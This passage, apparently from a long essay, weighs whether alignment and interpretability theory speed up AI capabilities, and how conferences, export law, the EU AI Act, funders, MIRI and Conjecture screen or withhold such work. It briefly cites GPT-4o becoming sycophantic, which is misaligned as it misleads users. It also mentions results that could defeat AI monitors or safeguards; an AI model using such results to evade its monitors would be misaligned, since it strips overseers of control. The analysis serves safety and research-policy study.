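Mamba-2 has the most direct claim, since Gu and Dao developed it from Mamba, which cites induction heads. The layers in Kimi and Qwen have a second ancestor. Linear attention stores each value $v$ in a memory matrix $S$ under its key $k$, simply by adding it in. If a text first pairs the key "a" with 2 and later with 5, looking up "a" returns 7. The delta rule fixes this by first checking what the memory already holds for that key and then correcting the difference. With a gate added, the update is

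$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

where $\alpha_t$ controls how much of the old memory survives and $\beta_t$ how strongly to correct it. With both set to 1 and keys of unit length, looking up "a" now returns 5.

The delta rule comes from work on simple learning machines around 1960. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber brought it into linear attention in a 2021 paper on fast weights, published before anyone had described induction heads. The gate comes from Mamba-2, which is named in the title of the 2024 paper that introduced Gated DeltaNet. Kimi Delta Attention refines the gate. LeMagIT's *Kimi K3*, an article in the French trade press, describes Kimi Delta Attention as inspired by models like Mamba while keeping the transformer's queries, keys and values. The link to interpretability therefore runs through Mamba and not the delta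 rule, and Gu and Dao describe even that link as an intuition.

The recall test has outlasted H3, and researchers still use it on new designs. *Log-Linear Attention* (2025) calls a harder version, with many keys to look up, a "standard diagnostic benchmark", and describes Gated DeltaNet as optimized for associative recall. In the hardest setting in *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026), a model is given 1,024 pairs and then tested on all of them in random order. A small version of the proposed layer recalled nearly all of 256 pairs but only 57% of 1,024. If Olsson's group sped up this line of research, it was probably by persuading people that a simple memory test, already in the literature, is relevant to language.

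Christopher Potts, a Stanford interpretability researcher, gives the field more credit. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) says the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, including H3. He also rejects the appeal to the bitter lesson. Language models can now handle very long texts partly because researchers found better ways to encode each token's position, and he says they did so by studying what transformers had learned. Better position encodings were one of the few exceptions to the bitter lesson that came up in the discussion of H3, so that exception may be a product of interpretability, broadly defined.

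Settling how much the insight mattered would take unusual evidence. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) carefully compares hybrids with 31.6 billion parameters that differ only in their recurrent layer, with the same attention layers, training recipe and 300 billion tokens. Such an experiment can measure what a layer adds, but not how much longer engineers would have taken to find it without reading about induction heads. The delay might have been short, because companies had strong reasons to want more efficient attention, several groups were working on it, and the delta rule was already published.

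Interpretability researchers have since turned to the hybrids. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the remaining attention layers in these models look up information, while the linear layers help work out what to look for. This may explain why the Gated State Spaces hybrid did so well in 2022 despite failing the recall tests, since its two attention layers could handle recall. A designer could also use the finding to decide where to put the attention layers, which take more compute, and this would begin another cycle of interpretability research informing model design.

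#### What safety got in return

The third premise compares gains, so the case also depends on how much interpretability has improved safety. One participant in the H3 discussion complained that people defend the field by saying it rarely produces lasting capability gains, even though it has improved alignment just as rarely. The same person thought papers using interpretability for capabilities far outnumbered those using it for alignment, and blamed exploratory research, which tries to understand transformers in general instead of their values. Others replied that such research aims at a deep understanding nobody has reached yet and may expose problems nobody thought to target. They also pointed to methods for steering a model by changing its internal activity, at least one of which grew out of interpretability.

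Potts, who loves the field, is almost as critical. In 2025 he wrote that interpretability hadn't come close to making AI safer. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, without anyone tracing a circuit as far as is publicly known. If Potts is right, induction heads had by then done more for the design of language models than for their safety, although the original paper was aimed at safety. That could still change, because a method for detecting deception would be very valuable if it arrived in time.

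### Settings that carry over from small models to large ones

µTransfer is the clearest success of theory in the strict sense, meaning definitions and proofs. It came from Tensor Programs, a series of papers in which Greg Yang, then at Microsoft, studied how neural networks behave as their layers become infinitely wide. This work was deep-learning theory, intended to understand and improve training, and wasn't alignment research.

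Before training a network, engineers have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. A bad choice can waste the whole run. Trying many values on a huge model costs too much, and the best value for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. A little arithmetic shows why. A unit in a hidden layer adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight:

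$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

At the start the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only like $\sqrt{n}$. Designers correct for this by starting wider layers with smaller weights. Training is different, because it moves all the weights in a coordinated way, each in the direction that pushes $h$ up (or each in the direction that pushes it down). Their effects then add up without cancelling. Under Adam, a common training algorithm that moves every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, a single step changes $h$ by an amount proportional to

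$$\eta\, n$$

If a company makes a network's hidden layers 16 times wider and keeps the old learning rate, each step is about 16 times too strong. Dividing the learning rate by 16 corrects this. Input and output layers need different corrections, and the infinite-width theory gives a complete set that keeps every layer learning at a useful rate as the network widens. With these corrections, the best settings for a narrow network stay close to the best settings for a wide one.

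In 2022 Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI tuned a model with 40 million parameters, copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7% as much compute as the full training run, whereas trying 20 combinations of settings on the large model would have taken 20 full runs.

µTransfer clearly drew on the theory, since the same person led both. It also lasted. Cerebras used the corrections in its Cerebras-GPT models in 2023, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi adapted them in 2025 for Falcon-H1, a hybrid that also contains Mamba-2 layers. The counterfactual is less certain. A company can train a range of small models, plot the best learning rate against size, and extend the curve, which is roughly what DeepSeek reported doing in 2024. Without Yang's theory, developers would probably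 have spent more on tuning, or settled for slightly worse models, without losing any particular ability.

The case contradicts a simple version of the second premise, that abstract mathematics takes many years to become useful. Yang was studying a training procedure that engineers already ran every day, and his theorem about infinitely wide networks, impractical as it sounds, gave them a rule for choosing numbers they already had to set. Direct preference optimization spread quickly for the same reason. Whether a result yields an instruction for an existing system seems to predict its uptake better than how abstract it is. An alignment theorist who studies how training works could produce such an instruction by accident, but one who works on functional decision theory is much less likely to.

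### Singular learning theory

Alignment researchers have adopted one theory that is about training. Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes models in which many settings of the parameters give exactly the same behaviour. A tiny example is

$$f(x) = abx$$

where $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $a = 1$, $b = 6$ define the same function. Neural networks are full of such redundancy, and standard statistical formulas, which assume a single best setting, fail for them.

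Watanabe showed that a Bayesian learner, one that weighs every possible setting against the data, compares solutions by a quantity that for large $n$ is roughly

$$F = nL + \lambda \log n$$

and prefers the lower value. Here $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ is the average error, and $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, measures how complicated the solution effectively is. A solution that many nearby settings produce has a low $\lambda$.

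Suppose a simple solution has $L = 0.11$ and $\lambda = 10$, while a more accurate one has $L = 0.10$ and $\lambda = 30$. With 1,000 examples the learner prefers the simple one, because its extra error adds a penalty of 10, while the other's extra complexity adds about 138. With 20,000 examples the penalties are 200 and 198, so the learner switches to the accurate solution. A small amount of extra data can therefore abruptly change what a system has learned. Researchers who apply the theory to alignment hope to detect such changes and to learn which data causes them. They often test it on induction heads, which form suddenly. Real training isn't Bayesian, so they have to check by experiment how well the theory describes it.

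*You Are What You Eat*, a 2025 position paper by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, argues that alignment needs a mathematical account of how structure in the data produces structure in the model. Its safety argument is that two models can perform equally well on every test and still have learned different things, which only shows when circumstances change. A mathematical account of this kind seems unlikely to help only with alignment. A developer who knew which examples teach a model honesty would probably also know which ones teach it to program.

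In early 2026, George Wang and Daniel Murfet proposed "patterning", which means working backwards from the structure they want in a model to the training data that would produce it. In early experiments, they made a small language model's induction circuit form sooner or later by giving some of its data more weight. Delaying a circuit could keep a model from learning something dangerous, and bringing one forward could save money. For now, a company can find better data without singular learning theory by training small models on several mixtures and keeping the best mixture. The theory would become a serious capability externality if it made those trials unnecessary, much as µTransfer did for the learning rate.

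### Looking for logical induction in a working product

Logical induction, functional decision theory and infra-Bayesianism have no well-known practical success comparable to µTransfer. Soares said in 2018 that people who build machine-learning systems didn't use his institute's theories. That statement may be out of date, and the absence of a famous example is weak evidence about what engineers have borrowed since.

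Raschka's notes on Kimi K3, a leading model, describe its main components: compressed expert layers, two more efficient forms of attention, a new way to connect distant layers, and the removal of position encodings. Nearly all of them save computing or memory, and none resembles a theory of ideal agents. Functional decision theory concerns how an agent should choose, so any influence it had would more likely be on training environments in which copies of a model have to cooperate than on architecture. Companies say little about those environments.

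Even a full description might not help, because each theory resembles older work that an engineer would be more likely to cite. Economists and control engineers were planning for the worst case over a set of possibilities long before infra-Bayesianism, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a well-known version in 1989. Statisticians have combined competing predictors since at least the 1990s, so a system that did this would look like ordinary machine learning even if its designer got the idea from the market in *Logical Induction*.

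Suppose an influence would leave a visible trace 30% of the time, and someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a given theory has influenced a product. If a thorough search finds nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} \approx 7\%$$

which is hardly reassuring if they were worried before. The better reasons to think these theories have done little are the ones that don't depend on a search: the algorithm for logical induction is hopelessly slow, and the other two don't tell an engineer what to change.

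### The selection problem

The historical examples that come to mind when people argue about theory and capabilities aren't a fair sample. When a theory leads to a successful system, the engineers may cite it, and other people retell the story. There is no story to retell when nobody uses a theory, or when an engineer uses one half remembered from a talk and never mentions it.

Potts ends his essay by consoling interpretability researchers with examples of fields that people once thought irrelevant, including number theory before modern encryption and theoretical physics before the atomic bomb. The examples are fair, but a list of obscure fields that became important can't show how often that happens, because it leaves out the fields that stayed obscure. Someone who reads a hundred forgotten theory papers and finds no products could just as easily make the opposite mistake of concluding that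 theory is harmless, when one case in a thousand could outweigh all the rest.

False credit adds another distortion. Suppose theorists publish 1,000 results, of which 10 influence a working system, and engineers acknowledge six of those 10. The engineers also cite five of the other 990 as inspirations because they are fashionable or make a good introduction, though the work would have gone the same way without them. A historian who counts acknowledgements will find 11 cases, which is close to the true number, but five of them are wrong and four real cases are missing. Studying those 11 to learn what kind of theory is risky would be misleading, because some were cited for their appeal rather than their influence. The H3 paper could be a case of real influence or of false credit, depending on how one reads the result for the other hybrid.

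A less biased method would start with a complete list, such as everything one research group published in a given year, and follow each result forward for a decade. This would count the failures but still miss uncredited influence, and a decade may be too short, as it would have been for Euler's theorem. Another method is to start from the parts of a leading model and trace each one back, asking at every step what else might have led to it. This works better for a layer in an open-weight model than for the training of a closed one.

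Neither method handles rare, large effects well, as Chan himself noted in the discussion of H3. He said that so few advances inspired by interpretability last that people learn very little from each case, but a single one that did last could have a very large effect. He didn't think his own observation about the past was a reason to publish everything.

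## How conferences, funders and law classify theoretical work

Conferences, governments and funders have to decide whether to publish or fund research while it is new, before its long-term effects are known. They mostly decide by sorting research into categories, and theory usually falls into one that gets little scrutiny. Sometimes this is because someone considered the risk and found it low, but often it is because the people who drew up the categories had other kinds of work in mind.

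### What conferences ask of authors

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society. The guidance allowed authors to declare the section not applicable if their work was very theoretical or was not aimed at a particular application. Many theorists did so, often in a single sentence.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a few hundred of these statements and sorted them by theme, including how specific and how uncertain the authors were and which areas of life they mentioned. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) covered the whole conference, which accepted about 1,900 papers, and examined, among other things, whether authors discussed harms alongside benefits. Both studies describe what authors wrote, but neither could check whether the authors were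 right. A theorist's one-line disclaimer might reflect careful thought or a rush to meet the deadline.

NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. In the 2026 version, authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" to 16 questions and justify each answer in a sentence or two. The organizers reject any paper that lacks the checklist, but a "no" or "N/A" is generally not a reason for rejection. The answers appear with the published paper.

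One question is specifically about theory, and it asks whether the paper states all its assumptions and proves its results correctly. The question about harm comes later. There, NeurIPS expects many papers to be "foundational research and not tied to particular applications, let alone deployments". Authors should still point out any "direct path" from their work to a negative application. The guidance gives two examples:

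- Better generative models could produce deepfakes for disinformation, so an author may reasonably mention this.
- A generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks could help people train deepfake generators faster, but its author doesn't need to mention this.

The second example is nearly a capability externality. On this test, neither the theory behind µTransfer nor direct preference optimization would need comment, though both changed how companies train models. The guidance also lists the harms to consider: those that arise when a technology works as intended, when it gives incorrect results, and when people misuse it. A more powerful system that somebody else builds later doesn't clearly fit any of these.

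The organizers have a good reason for drawing the line there. Most papers at a machine-learning conference are supposed to make machine learning work better, and if every author had to admit this, the answers would be useless. Many attendees also don't regard faster progress as a harm. But this means that an "N/A" on a theory paper doesn't indicate whether the result will advance capabilities.

The NeurIPS checklist's direct-path test works better for misuse. A proof that showed how to write requests that a company's monitor must let through would have a direct path to harm. Under its code of ethics, NeurIPS also expects anyone who exposes a security vulnerability to follow the system owners' disclosure procedures. A theorem about steering is harder to assess because it may acquire a direct path to harm years later, and the author fills in the checklist only once, before publication.

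Another question, about safeguards, applies only to data and models that authors release. The code's further reading lists one item under "dual use", a 2022 paper on drug discovery. The researchers changed a model that normally avoided toxic molecules so that it searched for them. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The danger came from a trained model and chemical data, neither of which a proof contains.

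The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) still requires an impact statement. For papers whose consequences are the well-established ones of advancing the field, authors can copy a standard statement that the work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Reviewers can flag a paper for an ethics committee, which sees the impact statement but can only comment. In extreme cases, the program chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds. The subjects ICML listed for ethics review in 2025 include privacy and legal compliance, with examples about personal information and copyrighted training data.

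The stock sentence is probably accurate for most theory papers. But authors use it whether or not they have assessed their work, so readers can't tell which of them did.

Much alignment theory does not get even this much screening. *Logical Induction* first appeared as a preprint, and Wentworth posts his work on a forum that does not require impact statements.

### Export control and the freedom to publish

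American export controls apply to information as well as goods. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign student in California can count as an export. Many university seminars would need a licence if ordinary science were not exempt.

The exception for fundamental research goes back to a Cold War dispute over how much the Soviet Union was learning from open American research. In 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which set a policy of keeping the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government was to classify the work. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly.

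The export regulations now use a similar definition that also includes mathematics. Research qualifies only if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons.

This definition depends on whether the research is open, not on what it could do. A theorist who publishes a result is therefore outside the rules, while an organization that keeps the same result internal, as MIRI does by default, can't rely on this exclusion. MIRI would still be unlikely to need a licence, because theories of ideal reasoning aren't on the list of controlled items. Excluding published work makes sense for export control, since a licence can't keep a published theorem from a foreign government, but the exclusion is no evidence that a theorem is harmless.

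*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the checks academics face when they work with colleagues in a rival country. National guidance typically tells them to consider whether others could misuse the knowledge, whether their partners have military links, and whether a partner's institution is under sanctions. They may also have to consult the US Commerce Control List, which includes items such as encryption software. Bucknall and colleagues complain that few of these tools address the specifics of a given technology. They also note, using nuclear research as an example, that precautions that seem adequate before a field becomes sensitive may not be adequate afterwards.

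American law treats some ideas as dangerous in themselves. Since 1946 the Atomic Energy Act has restricted information about the design of nuclear weapons, whoever works it out and whether or not the government paid for it. In 1979 the government obtained a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer had no access to secrets and had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere.

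A legislature can restrict theoretical work. When Congress restricted nuclear information in 1946, it knew which ideas it was worried about because atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities. No one can yet identify an equivalent idea in alignment theory.

### Thresholds that count computation

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts most research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. A proof is not an AI system or model, so the Act does not apply to it.

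The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models fall on those with "systemic risk". Their providers must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common approximation for the total is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in training. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the threshold.

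Theory can change what that number means. Suppose a theorem leads to a training method that needs half as much computing for the same result. The developer of this model could use it to match a model that would once have taken $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and still fall under the threshold. In general, if new methods make training $k$ times as efficient, a model at the threshold is about as capable as an older one trained with

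$$k \times 10^{25}$$

operations. The drafters anticipated this. The European Commission can change the threshold in response to better algorithms, and can designate a model that falls below it. A regulator would therefore deal with the consequences of the theorem when somebody had built the model, and would never need an opinion about the theorem.

Rules of this kind are practical because large training runs are expensive, need a lot of hardware, and belong to an identifiable company that can comply. A theorem has no operator, and anyone can copy it for free. To regulate theorems directly, officials would have to predict their applications, which Hardy couldn't do for his own subject. This is a reason to regulate models instead, but it doesn't settle how much risk the theorems carry.

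### How biology lists dangerous experiments

Regulation of knowledge has gone further in biology. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to transmit. In 2012 the US government adopted a similar policy for research it funds, which required review of work that involved one of 15 named pathogens and toxins and could be expected to produce one of seven listed effects. A broader policy followed in 2024, and a 2025 executive order called for replacing it.

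The 2012 policy covered research that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that somebody could directly misapply. This resembles the direct path in the NeurIPS checklist, but biologists also had a list to check their judgement against, and the review began before the experiment.

Exemptions for basic science may also not apply when the danger is specific enough. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government required him to get an export licence before sending the paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received it. European export rules exempt basic scientific research, but a Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the exemption didn't cover this work, partly because the research had a practical aim. An appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 without deciding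 whether the exemption applied.

A similar list for alignment theory might begin with results that show how to defeat a safeguard in use and results that let an owner give a system any goal. Reviewers could probably recognize both from a description of the theorem. A third entry, for results that make training or reasoning much more efficient, would be far more troublesome because it would cover a large part of machine-learning research, and the important cases often don't look important beforehand. Biologists can name a known danger such as smallpox, but a list for theory would have to describe consequences that nobody has seen yet. A short list could therefore help with misuse but would do little about capability externalities.

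### What funders and research planners ask

Funders can do more than conferences, because they choose what to support before the results exist. They can also put conditions in a grant.

An early attempt to help funders was *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, usually known as ARCHES. It covers 29 research directions, including corrigibility and the formal verification of machine-learning systems, and discusses harmful side effects for each. Critch and Krueger warn that none of the directions, including the theoretical ones, is guaranteed to help if people deploy the results without enough forethought. But each direction covers many results, so a funder can't use the discussion to identify which theorem might cause trouble.

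Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, wrote for governments and foundations that pay for alignment research. They describe four ways in which such support could backfire:

- It may advance capabilities more than safeguards.
- It may give people a false sense of security.
- It may make a system safe enough for its developer to deploy, but not safe enough for everybody else.
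- It may serve an owner who wants to do harm, which is the problem with steering theorems.

They think incidental insights probably matter little for capabilities, because so many people are already trying to build better systems. They worry more about researchers who describe capabilities work as alignment to get funding, especially from large programmes with vague aims. A theory programme could attract such researchers too, since much learning theory can be described as either capabilities or alignment work.

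#### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues call the third problem the "dangerous valley". Let $p$ be the chance that deploying a system leads to a catastrophe. The developer gains $b$ from deployment and would itself lose $l$ in a catastrophe, while society as a whole gains $B$ and would lose $L$. A selfish developer deploys when

$$p < \frac{b}{l}$$

but society benefits only when

$$p < \frac{B}{L}$$

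Suppose the developer stands to gain $10 billion from deploying a system and could lose $50 billion, while society stands to gain $30 billion and could lose $1 trillion. The developer will accept any risk below 20%, but society should accept only a risk below 3%. If the risk is 40%, the developer does not deploy the system. If alignment research lowers the risk to 10%, the developer deploys it, and society loses $70 billion on average. Society ends up better off than it was at the start only if further progress lowers the risk to, say, 1%.

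A theorem could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system without making it any safer. Every guarantee rests on assumptions, which an executive may forget. If the proof persuades the company that the risk is 1% when it is really 10%, even a company that cared about everyone would deploy. This can happen without anyone misusing the theorem or getting better at building AI, which are the usual worries about theory. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers state which hazards their work addresses and whether they expect it to hold for more capable systems. Theorists can do this easily because their papers already state the assumptions.

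#### Sharing with a few people

Guest and colleagues also suggest that people with a dual-use finding consider sharing it only with those who work on safeguards, perhaps through a national AI safety institute. They add that this will often be a mistake, because it goes against scientific openness and makes the finding harder to check and build on. The harm is especially great for theory, where an error may go unnoticed until the right specialist reads the proof.

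Guest and colleagues want funders to ask how far a project would reduce the risks of accidents and misuse, how far it might increase them, and whether anyone could prevent the increase. Applicants would answer in detail, and outside experts would look for faults in the answers. This would be a real assessment, but it would depend on the experts' judgment. Guest and colleagues admit that their own reviewers sometimes disagreed about which kinds of research best exemplify work that mainly reduces risk.

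#### Two British programmes

The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, is one of two British public programmes that support a good deal of theory. It seeks out researchers in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and learning theory. Learning theory is generally closer to practice than game theory, so a single publication rule for the whole programme would be too strict for game theory or too loose for learning theory.

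The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned its Safeguarded AI programme around mathematical models of the world and proofs that an AI system will behave acceptably within them. It intended to make the mathematical tools open source, but wanted the machine-learning work done by an organization that could show strong governance and security. This follows the usual assumption that theory is safe to share and trained systems need protection. The assumption is a sensible starting point, and sharing the mathematics makes it easier to check, but owners of AI systems could also use the tools with bad specifications.

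### Rating safety research for cooperation between rivals

Governments that compete over AI have a more specific reason to classify safety research by risk, because they may want to work on it together. Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of this research against four risks of cooperation: it might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

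| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals sensitive information | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

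Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols may be the areas best suited to cooperation. Verification here means checking claims about a system, such as how much computing went into training it, and protocols are agreed procedures and standards. The ratings are based on argument, not measurement, but each comes with reasons that a reader can dispute. The main reason given for verification is that confirming something already known about a system doesn't improve the system. The researchers allow for exceptions, because formal methods could uncover properties that the developers didn't know about.

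Alignment theory isn't one of the four areas. The closest topic is the "science of evaluations", the theoretical basis for testing AI. Bucknall and colleagues expect this work to carry less risk of revealing sensitive information or providing opportunities for harm (the last two columns of the table) because it is more foundational. They don't say that foundational work is less likely to advance capabilities, a claim that would be harder to defend.

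In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. This made very deep networks much easier to train, and transformers still use the same kind of connection. Although the work was experimental, it was open, foundational research of the kind that export rules do not restrict, and it helped developers around the world.

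They also give a case where sharing an idea worked well. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. An alignment theorem would be just as easy to share if it covered only safety and revealed nothing about how to build more capable systems, though Soares and Wentworth doubt that the most useful theorems will meet that condition.

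### When light scrutiny is reasonable

Some of this neglect may be a sensible way to save people's time. Suppose a conference receives 2,000 theory papers, of which two are dangerous, and its reviewers would catch half of the dangerous ones but wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They would catch one dangerous paper and flag about 100 harmless ones. Experts would have to read all the flagged papers, which would delay some good work.

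Whether that is worth doing depends on the harm. If $h$ is the harm that catching a dangerous paper prevents and $d$ is the cost of examining one flagged paper, the review pays when

$$h > 101\,d$$

For most misuse of most theorems, $h$ is probably too small to justify a review. For something like Turner's paper on plutonium, a hundred unnecessary reviews would have been a small burden by comparison. A conference that weighed these burdens against the possible harm and then chose light scrutiny would have assessed the risk. The instructions from NeurIPS and ICML give no sign of such an assessment, and the deepfake example determines the answer for capability externalities before any assessment takes place.

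The legal categories require even less judgement about individual results, since they depend on whether researchers publish, whether a product exists or how much computing power someone used. A theorist can correctly tick "N/A", qualify as doing fundamental research and fall outside the AI Act without anyone, even the theorist, considering what effects the theorem might have.

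## Deciding what to publish

Conferences and laws place few requirements on theoretical work, so the researchers who wrote it usually decide whether to publish. Most decide informally, but a few organizations and researchers have written down how they choose. Their defaults range from releasing nearly everything to releasing almost nothing.

### MIRI's policy of non-disclosure

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about publishing dangerous AI research. Nate Soares gave five reasons for it:

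1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of human extinction.
2. Half-confused ideas would be of little use to outsiders.
3. Researchers make faster progress when they don't have to explain themselves to a wide audience.
4. Insights about alignment might lead to more capable AI, and researchers think more freely when they needn't worry about that.
5. Even when such a worry turns out to be silly, it's better to examine it before releasing an idea to the world than before mentioning it to a colleague.

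Only the last two concern danger, and even they are partly about getting more research done. Soares and others at MIRI had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't worked out. Researchers reported that their brainstorming went further at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long approval process. These reports come from people who favoured the policy, but the effect is plausible, because someone who has to decide whether an idea is safe for the public before saying it aloud will leave some ideas unsaid.

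MIRI had worried about individual results before 2018. It ran checks on logical induction, and Anna Salamon recalls that it did something similar with timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory and even further from engineering. MIRI published both, so presumably it found nothing serious. Under the new policy, MIRI also needed a reason to publish a result.

Soares also listed the policy's drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, speed up work elsewhere, get feedback, and raise money. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain relationships. He expected to offset some of the damage to recruitment and wasn't very worried about slowing other groups, but he expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. By 2018, MIRI had more money and less interest in outreach.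 A small group that still needs money and outreach would struggle to copy the policy.

The policy was looser in practice than it sounds. If everyone on a project thought the work should obviously be public, they could publish it without much bureaucracy. One researcher whom MIRI funded kept releasing nearly everything, and avoided having to decide what to withhold by dropping any line of work that seemed likely to increase risk.

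#### What came of the private research

The policy soon made it hard to judge MIRI's progress from outside. Scott Garrabrant, who led its work on agent foundations, had predicted how far each research area would advance in 2018. In its review of the year, MIRI scored its published work below his prediction in three of the five areas. But more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected, so the scores didn't measure overall progress, and donors reading the review couldn't tell whether results were weak or just unpublished. MIRI therefore stopped registering predictions.

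Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the main private project had "largely failed". MIRI had been trying to find new foundations for AI that wouldn't rely on gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights. Soares didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Most of MIRI's other research was private too. The exceptions included infra-Bayesianism and Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that doesn't take the boundary between an agent and its surroundings for granted.

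MIRI then made policy and public communication its priorities because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction (MIRI, 2024). It announced this change without revisiting the non-disclosure policy. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said that, in their personal view, a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee also thought that many of the agent foundations team's ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency.

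The projects differed in more than whether they were published, so their outcomes don't establish that publishing worked and secrecy didn't. The failed ones were more speculative, and an idea that nobody outside MIRI has seen can't influence anyone. The clearer loss from secrecy is the record of failures. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that, for some research areas, nobody knows what MIRI tried and what went wrong, so another group could spend years repeating the same failed work. MIRI may have a good reason for silence even here, because an approach that fails as a foundation for safe AI might still interest someone who only wants powerful AI, but outsiders have no way to check.

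### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Conjecture, a London company that began working on alignment in 2022, wrote more detailed rules. The version of its *Internal Infohazard Policy* that it posted on a forum says an alignment company needs such rules because people looking for ways to align AI will sometimes find ways to make it more capable. The rules cover only information that could speed up progress towards AGI.

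Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) classifies every project as secret, private or public. A secret project has a written list of the individuals who may know about it. A private project is open to certain groups, such as the whole company or a circle of alignment researchers. The chief executive, Connor Leahy, is the appointed coordinator and has access to everything. The table shows who decides.

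| Decision | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Start a project as secret | Anyone may ask, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal |
| Let another person into a secret | The members, with a final veto for the coordinator |
| Move a project from secret to private | Every member and the coordinator |
| Move a project from private to public | Every member, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
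| Make a known project secret | The coordinator and usually the project leader |

Anyone, including senior managers, who leaks a secret on purpose loses their job. Staff may admit that they are keeping a secret, and should do so if asked.

Conjecture's list of presumed hazards includes any specific new theory that leads to faster training, along with code and techniques that do the same. It also includes the fact that Conjecture is interested in a technique somebody else has already published, because revealing that interest could draw attention to the technique. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. The list doesn't include definitions that have no bearing on training. But Conjecture also tells staff to start any conceptual project as secret if it could conceivably advance capabilities, and if Soares is right about deep theories, that rule covers most of the ambitious ones.

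Conjecture's secrecy rules suit theory badly in two ways. Conjecture asks people to share secrets aloud and keep them out of writing where possible, but hardly anyone can check a long proof by listening to it. The rules also cover in detail who may know a secret but give little guidance on recognizing which ideas should be secret. Beyond a handful of examples, that depends on the judgement of the coordinator and the project leader.

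### Hobbhahn and Chan: match the audience to the result

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) for researchers who have no coordinator to ask. They describe three ways understanding a network could help someone build a better one. A finding might improve a model directly, though they knew of no case. It might inspire a new design, as induction heads did for the H3 architecture. Interpretability tools might also speed up ordinary engineering by showing whether a model has learned a concept, which lets developers adjust its training and check the effect more quickly.

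One recommendation is to weigh how easily a result advances alignment against how easily it advances capabilities. Foundational insights carry the most capabilities risk because they can change how people design or train networks. Methods that only detect something, such as probing (training a simple classifier to find out whether a network represents a given fact), carry less. A further instance of a known finding carries very little.

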